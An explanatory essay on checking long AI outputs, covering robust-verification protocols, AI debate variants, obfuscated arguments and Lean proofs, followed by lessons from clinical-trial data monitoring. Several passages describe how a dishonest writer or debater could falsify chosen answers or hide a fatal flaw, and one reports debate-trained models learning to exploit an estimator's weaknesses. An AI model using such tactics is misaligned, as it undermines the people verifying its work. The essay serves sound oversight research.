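An output is *robust* if its conclusion stays the same when a small share of its units are wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a checker can verify such a conclusion with few human judgements and no second AI model. They call a calculation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Changing an answer may also change later questions that depend on it, and the result must stay the same then too.

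Their most efficient protocol for robust calculations works as follows:

1. The writer carries out the whole calculation and lists every question with its answer.
2. The writer commits to the list by sending a short code computed from it. The code allows the writer to reveal any entry later and prove that it was on the list.
3. The writer proves, with a cryptographic method based on PCPs, that the committed list contains the right questions and that its answers lead to the stated conclusion.
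4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The writer reveals them, and the checker puts the same questions to the oracle.
5. The checker accepts the conclusion if the proof is valid and all the sampled answers match.

If at most a share ε of the answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is still right. If more are wrong, a random sample of 2/ε answers misses all the errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. At ε = 5%, that means checking 40 questions, and checking 59 would lower the risk to 5%. Ordinary sampling requires the same numbers at a 5% error rate, but here robustness turns a low error rate into evidence that the conclusion holds, and the formal proof covers the reasoning that connects the answers to the conclusion.

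A reader can use the same idea without cryptography. Suppose a report classifies 200 studies, counts 120 that found a benefit, and concludes that more than half did. That conclusion is false only if at least 20 classifications are wrong. Twenty-seven random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors, if the checker recognises every error. The reader also has to confirm the count of 120, which takes a few seconds with a spreadsheet. Election auditors use the winner's margin in the same way.

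The protocol also assumes that the checker has an exact description of the calculation, even if the calculation is too long to carry out. The writer must be able to predict or obtain the human answers, and must lack the computing power to break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues give another version that resists a writer with unlimited computing power, but it takes many more rounds of messages, and it needs more human answers when later questions depend on earlier ones.

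The main uncertainty is whether real tasks are robust enough. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. Yet their opening example, training a model to write long legal contracts, fits the requirement badly. It comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If all 200 clauses must be right, one wrong judgement changes the result, so ε must be below 1/200 and the protocol would call for more than 400 checks.

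Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but does little against a writer who chooses which answers to falsify. Five opinions on each of the contract's 200 clauses make 1,000 recorded answers, and the writer can hide a bad clause by falsifying three of its five. A random sample would need 631 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one of those three, while one lawyer could read the whole contract with 200 judgements.

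Chen and colleagues' other protocol doesn't need a robust conclusion, but the oracle's answers must follow a polynomial of limited degree. The writer commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers, and the checker compares them with the oracle at one random point. Different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point, so one question to the oracle is enough. Any database can be extended into this form, so the method could verify that a report used a fixed dataset correctly. It doesn't suit human judgement, because most points on the polynomial don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

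### A second model that points to the fault

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Their mathematical analysis gave both models unlimited computing power, so it didn't show that a real model would have enough to argue honestly and win. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest model needs little more computing than the task itself, and the amount of human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the task.

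The simplest version has three stages:

1. The first model does the task and writes out every step.
2. The second model names one step it considers wrong, along with the earlier lines that the step uses.
3. A person reads only that step and those lines. The first model wins if the step is right, and the second wins if it is wrong.

If a second model repeats the work of the 64-step derivation and points to a faulty step, a person has to make only one judgement, instead of the 61 that a random sample needs. If all the steps are right, there is no faulty step to point to. If the result is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the lines it uses, and the second model will find it. The conclusion doesn't have to be robust, because the second model searches the whole derivation.

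Because human judgements also vary from person to person, a more elaborate version has the first model estimate how likely people are to answer yes to each question. In an example from the paper, a model reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study because it estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second model objects, human raters judge that study, and the first model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

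The number of ratings needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to the judgements. Let K be the most that the probability of the final answer can change, in percentage points, for each point by which the judgement probabilities shift. The number of ratings grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even at K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which is impractical, though it suffices for a theorem. In the worst case, K is roughly as large as the number of steps. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is about 32 for the 1,000-action record. So when judgements vary, debate also needs a conclusion that is fairly robust to changes in them.

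Both versions assume that one of the models is honest and competent. Chen and colleagues object that the two models may differ in ability and that neither is guaranteed to be truthful. The models must also predict human judgements accurately, and the first model must write its argument in steps that a person could judge.

The second model's competence matters most after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues envisage using debate without a human judge. The user would trust the first model's answer unless the second model objected. In the Hard2Verify tests, GPT-5 often failed to find the first error, so if a model of that ability didn't object to a proof, that would be only weak evidence that the proof is sound.

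### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A second model may correctly reject a conclusion without being able to identify where the argument fails. *Debate update*, a 2020 post about debates between people in front of human judges, reports that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 100 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, and finding the false one would take years of computing. The honest opponent has to name one claim and has a 1% chance of guessing right. To the judge, the argument looks the same as a sound one whose opponent has run out of objections.

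Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the first model to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so an opponent who works through them will find any fault. Writing out every step takes a lot of work. For a large change to a program, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues within that claim until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge, so the protocol doesn't require the full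 argument.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a 99% probability. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't reliably pick one whose probability is clearly wrong, and the estimator wins on average. The theorem shows that the estimator can do this with computing power comparable to the prover's.

The drawback is that a sound argument can lose in the same way. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one, the estimator can still rate each at 99%. The prover can show that any one rating is one point too low, but that hardly counts against the estimator. Yet if the doubts are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true. The protocol guarantees success for an honest prover only if the prover can find a *stable* way to split the claim, in which small changes to the probabilities don't affect the conclusion. If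 the prover can't, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is sound.

For a code change, the prover might make its argument stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. A mathematical proof that needs every step is much harder to present in a stable form. So prover-estimator debate protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but can't certify every sound one.

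### Proofs that a program checks

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof, so people don't need to sample them. The writer expresses the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they wanted.

A small slip in a statement can change a theorem. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2". This version allows p and q to be the same prime, so it follows at once from the ancient result that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the short proof because every step would be correct.

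A person therefore has to read the final statement, every custom definition it uses, and the list of assumptions behind the proof, which Lean can print. Sampling makes no sense here, since one wrong definition can make the theorem worthless. This material is usually far shorter than the proof.

Leech and colleagues counted about 300 papers with a complete Lean certificate among those that OpenAI released in October 2026. Readers of those papers still have to compare each formal theorem with the open problem it is supposed to solve, but they don't have to search the certified proofs for faulty inferences.

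Comparing formal statements with the originals needs care. When the FaithSieve system translated individual proof steps into Lean, its automatic comparison missed most of the mismatches. Formalising a whole proof leaves fewer statements to compare, because the intermediate ones can safely differ from the written proof as long as the final theorem matches the original and Lean accepts the proof.

Research on debate gives two examples of what people have to look for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to check their theorem about varying human judgements, but the Lean proof covers a slightly different protocol from the one in the paper. The formal version uses an outside source of randomness, whereas in the written protocol the two models generate the random numbers together. The numerical constants differ too, and the researchers advise readers who are unsure to trust the formal ones. The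 proof also can't show that real models will behave like the honest debaters in the theorem.

In the second example, an early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition. A proof assistant should reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether a corrected definition still describes the arguments that people want to accept.

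A proof assistant can't check most of the 200-claim report, because it can't verify whether a source supports a claim. Software can check all of the report's totals, unit conversions and other calculations, which leaves the person more time for claims that need judgement.

### What people have tried so far

Machine-checked proof has the clearest record of these methods on long AI outputs, as the October release shows. Chen and colleagues report that cryptographic proofs built on the PCP idea are also widely used, and cite a system for private digital payments. Researchers have applied similar methods to AI. Chiesa and colleagues cite proofs that a particular neural network, in some cases a large language model, computed a given output. Such a proof can show that a certain model wrote a report, but not that the report is true.

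The evidence on debate is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with language models as both debaters and judges, which showed some signs that debate led to more accurate judgements on standard test questions. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried prover-estimator debate on questions about passages often several thousand words long. They trained two copies of a model with about one billion parameters, one as the prover and one as the estimator, and used stronger AI models in place of the human judge. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

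Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what the models learn in training. The models may also have been too weak for their roles, since the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. The result is a warning that a theorem about ideal players doesn't guarantee success in training, but we can infer little from it about how today's leading models would do.

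Chen and colleagues have developed their protocols only in theory. They leave it to future work to find out which realistic tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols can run efficiently.

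## Partial checking of records in clinical trials

Medical researchers have checked long records against their sources for decades, and they have compared partial checking with full checking in a randomised study. At each hospital or clinic taking part in a clinical trial, known as a *site*, staff copy details from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, sends monitors to the sites to compare these forms with the original records, which is called *source data verification*. Many sponsors used to have monitors check every data point. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

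### The rules on partial checking

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) points out that full verification was a tradition, not a legal requirement. It also summarises two documents from 2013 that encouraged sponsors to give it up. In one, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw little benefit in verifying everything and recommended checking critical data for a sample of patients and visits. In the other, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) criticised using a single monitoring model for all trials.

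The main international standard is the Good Clinical Practice guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of academic trials in the UK, quotes the instruction in the 2016 version, E6(R2), that sponsors develop "a systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach". Under the current version, E6(R3), dated January 2025, monitors may compare a sample of the trial data with the source records and adjust the sample based on earlier results.

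Sponsors were slow to change. Hamidi and colleagues put industry adoption of reduced verification at only 20% before the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What monitors check in full and what they sample

In *risk-based monitoring*, the sponsor first assesses how risky the trial is. A trial counts as low-risk if the treatment is about as safe as standard care, the main outcome is easy to measure and the procedures are simple. The sponsor then decides which data are critical enough to check for every patient and how much of the rest to sample.

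The best-tested set of rules comes from ADAMON, a German study that Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) report in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*:

| | Low-risk trial | Intermediate risk, site without noticeable problems | Intermediate risk, site with noticeable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | One per site | Usually at least one a year | Usually at least three a year |
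| Patient exists and gave consent | All patients | All patients | All patients |
| Other key data | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 50% of patients |
| Every data point | No patients | One patient | One patient |

The monitor checks all the data for one patient from the site's random sample to reveal systematic errors. For example, if a clinic enters weights in pounds on a form that asks for kilograms, every patient's weight is wrong, and one complete check will show it.

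Between visits, staff at the trial's headquarters look for unusual patterns in the data from all the sites. This is called *central monitoring*, or *central statistical monitoring* when it relies on statistical tests. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, cites evidence that the statistical version improves several indicators of data quality. Possible warning signs include many missing values, slow answers to queries, and an unusually high or low number of serious adverse events (grave medical problems that patients suffer during the trial). A low number may mean that staff are failing to report them.

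A site that shows problems gets more visits and a larger sample. *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* (Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues, 2021) describes a small diabetes trial in which monitors scored each site's risks every month. When the scores and central monitoring revealed a problem at one partially checked site, the sponsor resumed full checking there and looked for the cause.

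### ADAMON: a randomised comparison

Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to one of two kinds of monitoring. Monitors verified all the data for every patient at 104 sites and followed the rules in the table at the other 109. The researchers assigned whole sites instead of individual patients because a monitor who finds a mistake retrains the site's staff, which affects all later patients.

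Full checking took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site. To see what it achieved, independent auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received examined patients' files. In most trials, they did this after recruitment had ended. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, choice of patients, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of serious adverse events. They didn't count violations the site had already corrected.

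The auditors examined 1,618 patients at 156 sites and found at least one major violation for 996 of them, or 62%. The raw rates were 64% with full checking and 59% with partial checking, but these mix very different trials, so the main analysis compared sites within each trial and allowed for clustering by site. The estimated effect of partial checking was −0.04 on the logit scale, with a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.33.

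A difference on the logit scale is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so −0.04 means the odds of a violation were about 4% lower with partial checking. The interval runs from 33% lower to 39% higher. Before the study, the researchers decided to call partial checking "non-inferior" if the whole interval was below 0.60 on the logit scale, and it was. At most, full checking could have lowered the share of patients with a violation by 8.2 percentage points.

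That last figure is more informative than the finding of non-inferiority, because the margin of 0.60 turned out to be generous. The researchers had expected violations in 5% to 10% of patients. At 7%, the margin would have allowed a rise to 12%, but at the much higher rates they found, it would have allowed a rise from 50% to about 65%.

Among patients whose data the monitors checked in all five areas, they reported problems for 62.0% under full checking and 64.1% under partial checking, so the sample gave a similar estimate of how often problems occurred. But partial checking didn't identify every affected patient. Monitors reported problems for 62% of the audited patients at fully checked sites and only 33% at partially checked ones.

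Full checking uncovered many more problems, but the auditors later found about as many violations as with partial checking, partly because monitors often couldn't repair what they found. A monitor can ask a site to report a missed adverse event, but can't go back and perform a blood test that the clinic skipped before treatment. Some trials also responded weakly to monitors' reports. Neither kind of monitoring seemed to prevent mistakes, as violations didn't consistently fall among the later patients at a site.

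Full checking may have helped in one area, the reporting of serious adverse events. The auditors found 290 such events that sites had reported late or not at all. At fully checked sites, 18% of these were still unreported, compared with 31% at partially checked sites. More visits may have led sites to report some events late that they would otherwise not have reported at all.

The study excluded high-risk trials, where the risk-based rules require almost as much checking as the traditional approach. It also didn't test whether the violations changed any trial's conclusions. Many violations were formal, such as a missing or late date beside a patient's signature, and the researchers blame some of them on needlessly complicated trial rules. Full checking added little to partial checking in this study, but violations were so common in both groups that the result isn't evidence that either approach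 worked well.

### Other comparisons of monitoring methods

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review by Cochrane, which evaluates medical evidence, found only eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. Two large ones compared risk-based with extensive monitoring. Together they gave a risk ratio of 1.03 for major or critical findings (95% interval 0.81 to 1.33), where values below 1 favour the risk-based approach. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate and that of most of the rest as low or very low. Kondo and colleagues note that OPTIMON, a French randomised study, failed to show that risk-based monitoring was non-inferior. That result does not show that risk-based monitoring caused harm, so the question remains open in OPTIMON's setting.

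Researchers in START, an international HIV trial, tested whether sites needed monitoring visits. Every site had central monitoring and local checks by its own staff, and a randomly chosen half also had an annual visit. Cochrane reports major or critical findings for 6.4% of patients at the sites with visits and 3.8% at the others, so some problems went undetected without visits. None of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results, and the visits cost about $2 million.

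Choosing which sites to visit has proved difficult. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports on TEMPER, a study within three cancer trials. The study paired 42 sites that had set off central warning signs with 42 similar sites that had set off few or none. Monitors visited both groups and found at least one new major or critical problem at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

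Many of those problems involved a failure to ask patients for consent again after a minor change in the known side effects. Excluding these consent problems, 86% of flagged sites and 60% of unflagged sites had serious problems, so the warning signs were somewhat informative. But a sponsor who visited only flagged sites would still have missed serious problems at more than half of the unflagged ones. TEMPER therefore supports the earlier advice to randomly check some of the parts that look safe.

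### What full verification finds and changes

Sheetz and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed trials, using records from a company that supplies software for trial data. Sites or sponsors had corrected 3.7% of the data after first entry. In the median trial, verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data, while automatic queries and other reviews prompted most of the other corrections. These figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. The analysis comes from TransCelerate, an industry group that promotes risk-based monitoring, and most of its authors worked for drug companies.

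Verification may do more to uncover missing information. In the median trial, sites entered 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week. Sites would have entered some of these anyway, because laboratory results arrive late and doctors need time to assess them. But software can't flag an event that was never entered, so a person may have to read the patient's record to find it.

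Sheetz and colleagues distinguish between reading the medical record for what happened to the patient (*source data review*) and comparing the entries on the trial's form with that record (*source data verification*). A form can match the record exactly even if the patient should never have been in the trial. Eight companies classified 1,376 major or critical audit findings by cause, and linked 39% to source data review and only 11% to verification.

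Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, measured how full verification changed one trial's results. Near the end of the trial, monitors verified the important data for all 533 patients across 75 UK centres. They found 29 deaths missing from the original data and 13 wrong or conflicting dates of death, two of them off by a year. These errors were spread evenly between the two treatments, and the survival result hardly changed. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 1.18 before and after verification.

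The result for tumour shrinkage changed much more. The odds ratio in favour of the new treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two sets of data contained different scans, but it remained statistically significant. Even among the 460 scans classified in both sets, 13.5% were classified differently, because judging a scan is partly subjective.

The verified data also contained errors. The monitors missed 35 scans and failed to recognise four ineligible patients whom the original data had identified. Taking dates of death from the national death register gave almost the same survival result as verifying survival data at the sites, and cost an estimated £2,023, compared with £21,412.

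A more recent case comes from I-SPY COVID, a US trial of 11 treatments for severe COVID-19. The pandemic ruled out site visits, so the researchers had staff complete a short daily checklist for each patient and monitored the data centrally. After the treatment groups had closed, a government funder required them to verify part of the data. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report the outcome:

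- Monitors checked some or all of the data for 333 of the 1,111 patients, a total of 340,532 data fields.
- They changed 1,234 fields, or 0.36%.
- Nine patients' recovery dates changed, by a median of two days.
- Monitors found two adverse events that were missing from the trial's database.
- No conclusion about any treatment changed.

The work took about 61,000 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each changed field. The sites and monitors had chosen which patients to check, so the 0.36% may not hold for the other patients, even though the number of fields is large.

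Kondo and colleagues used a better design to find out what partial checking misses. Their trial had 67 patients at 11 sites. At the partially checked sites, monitors verified all the data for one patient and only consent, eligibility and a few other items for the rest. After the last patient's final visit, the monitors went back and checked everything they had skipped, and found no errors in the critical data. Partial checking reduced the time on site from 12.0 to 9.7 hours per patient, or about 19%, although the paper reports 30%. The sites weren't randomised. The sponsor assigned partial checking to the sites it considered low-risk, so they might have done well under any system.

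Full checking can still leave the data somewhat cleaner. Kondo and colleagues cite an analysis of three large trials that found error rates of 0.27% with full verification and 0.53% with partial verification. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports similarly low error rates from quality control of a cancer trial. Staff checked the key data for every patient and found errors in 0.47% of 7,686 data points. They checked the supporting data for only 25 of 486 patients and found errors in 0.18% of 59,261 data points. The second rate looks more precise than it is, because all those data points came from 25 patients and errors may cluster by patient.

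### The case for caution

Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of verification and found none that measured its sensitivity against a known correct answer. Trials have strict rules for calibrating measuring devices but none for calibrating the people who check the data. Without knowing the sensitivity of verification, nobody can calculate how many critical errors a reduced scheme will miss. Hamidi and colleagues therefore argue that cutting verification blindly conflicts with good practice. They also suggest that partial and full checking may perform alike because both miss so many errors, in which case ADAMON's result is also a criticism of full checking.

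Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, interviewed three monitors at a Swiss hospital that used ADAMON's approach. All three welcomed the initial risk assessment but worried about missing systematic errors. If a clinic misunderstands a rule and the next visit is six months away, the same mistake can affect every patient who joins in the meantime. Two would rather have checked all the data for a few patients than scattered items for many. The third thought sites would become less careful if they knew nobody was checking, although ADAMON's results showed no sign that monitoring prevented mistakes.

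The hospital's risk categories also seemed to be a poor guide to where mistakes would occur. Across 43 studies, those rated high-risk tended to have fewer problems, perhaps because researchers plan dangerous studies more carefully. One study rated low-risk had inexperienced staff and no electronic database, and its monitors skipped the opening visit because of the rating. They recorded 710 findings over four later visits, partly because the study was very large, with more than 2,000 planned patients. The categories mainly reflected how much harm a treatment could do, while the number of mistakes seemed to depend more on the staff and their systems. A checker who scores claims by their consequences should likewise score the chance of error separately.

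The risk of fraud is a reason to visit trial sites, but visits can miss it. Hamidi and colleagues mention that the US National Institutes of Health tightened its monitoring rules after fraud was discovered in a large group of cancer trials. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a site in the Second European Stroke Prevention Study that fabricated data on 438 patients. On-site monitoring missed the fraud, and central monitoring detected it first. Comparing a form with a medical record does little to expose fraud if the same person invented both, but invented data may look odd next to data from other sites.

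### What carries over to AI outputs

ADAMON's rules adapt easily to the 200-claim report. The checker could read all 15 claims behind the recommendation, check a random 20% of the other 185 (37 claims), and check one random page completely, including every source it cites. If serious problems turn up, the checker could raise the 20% to 50%. If ten of the 185 claims are false, a random sample of 37 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one is false, the chance is 20%.

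The Japanese trial's treatment of unfamiliar sites is also worth copying. A site that the sponsor knew nothing about had full checks throughout, and even a familiar one had them until monitors had assessed its risks. Similarly, someone who starts using a new model could check the first few outputs completely before moving to samples, because a good record with one model is weak evidence about its successor. They could do the same when using an old model for a new kind of task.

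An independent source can replace some of the reading, as the death register did in the cancer trial. If an AI report gives the populations of 50 cities, comparing all 50 with an official table is faster than opening the report's citations, and can also reveal errors in those citations.

ADAMON's main result applies less well to AI reports, because monitors could repair so few of the violations they found. A checker can usually correct or delete a false claim in a report. Full checking followed by correction should therefore improve a report more than it improved the trials, provided that the checker recognises most of the errors. A company could still use the study's method by randomly assigning AI reports to full or partial checking and having auditors who don't know the assignment count the remaining errors.

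Checking a trial form is also easier than judging many AI claims. A checker can clearly tell whether two dates match, and Tudur Smith and colleagues found conflicting dates of death for only 2.4% of patients. Judging whether a paragraph fairly summarises a study is more like classifying scans, where disagreement was several times as common.

The biggest difference is how much error the conclusion can tolerate. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* notes that random errors cause almost no bias in large randomised trials. Suppose a trial has 500 patients in each of two groups, and 20% recover with the old treatment and 30% with the new one. If staff record 1% of all outcomes wrongly at random, the expected recorded rates become 20.6% and 30.4%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 9.8, which doesn't change the conclusion.

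Now suppose that the ten wrong records all belong to patients on the new treatment whom staff marked as recovered when they weren't. The difference grows to 12 points, so the same number of errors distorts the result ten times as much. Random assignment and keeping staff unaware of who receives which treatment make such one-sided errors less likely. An AI-written report has no such protection. A model that has already drafted a recommendation may misread several sources as supporting it, and those errors will add up instead of cancelling out.

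I-SPY COVID's conclusions all still held after 1,234 corrections, but a single error that nobody can repair invalidates a proof. Where one failure would be serious, trials check every record instead of a sample. For example, monitors confirm every patient's consent. The equivalent for a proof is to check every step the conclusion depends on.
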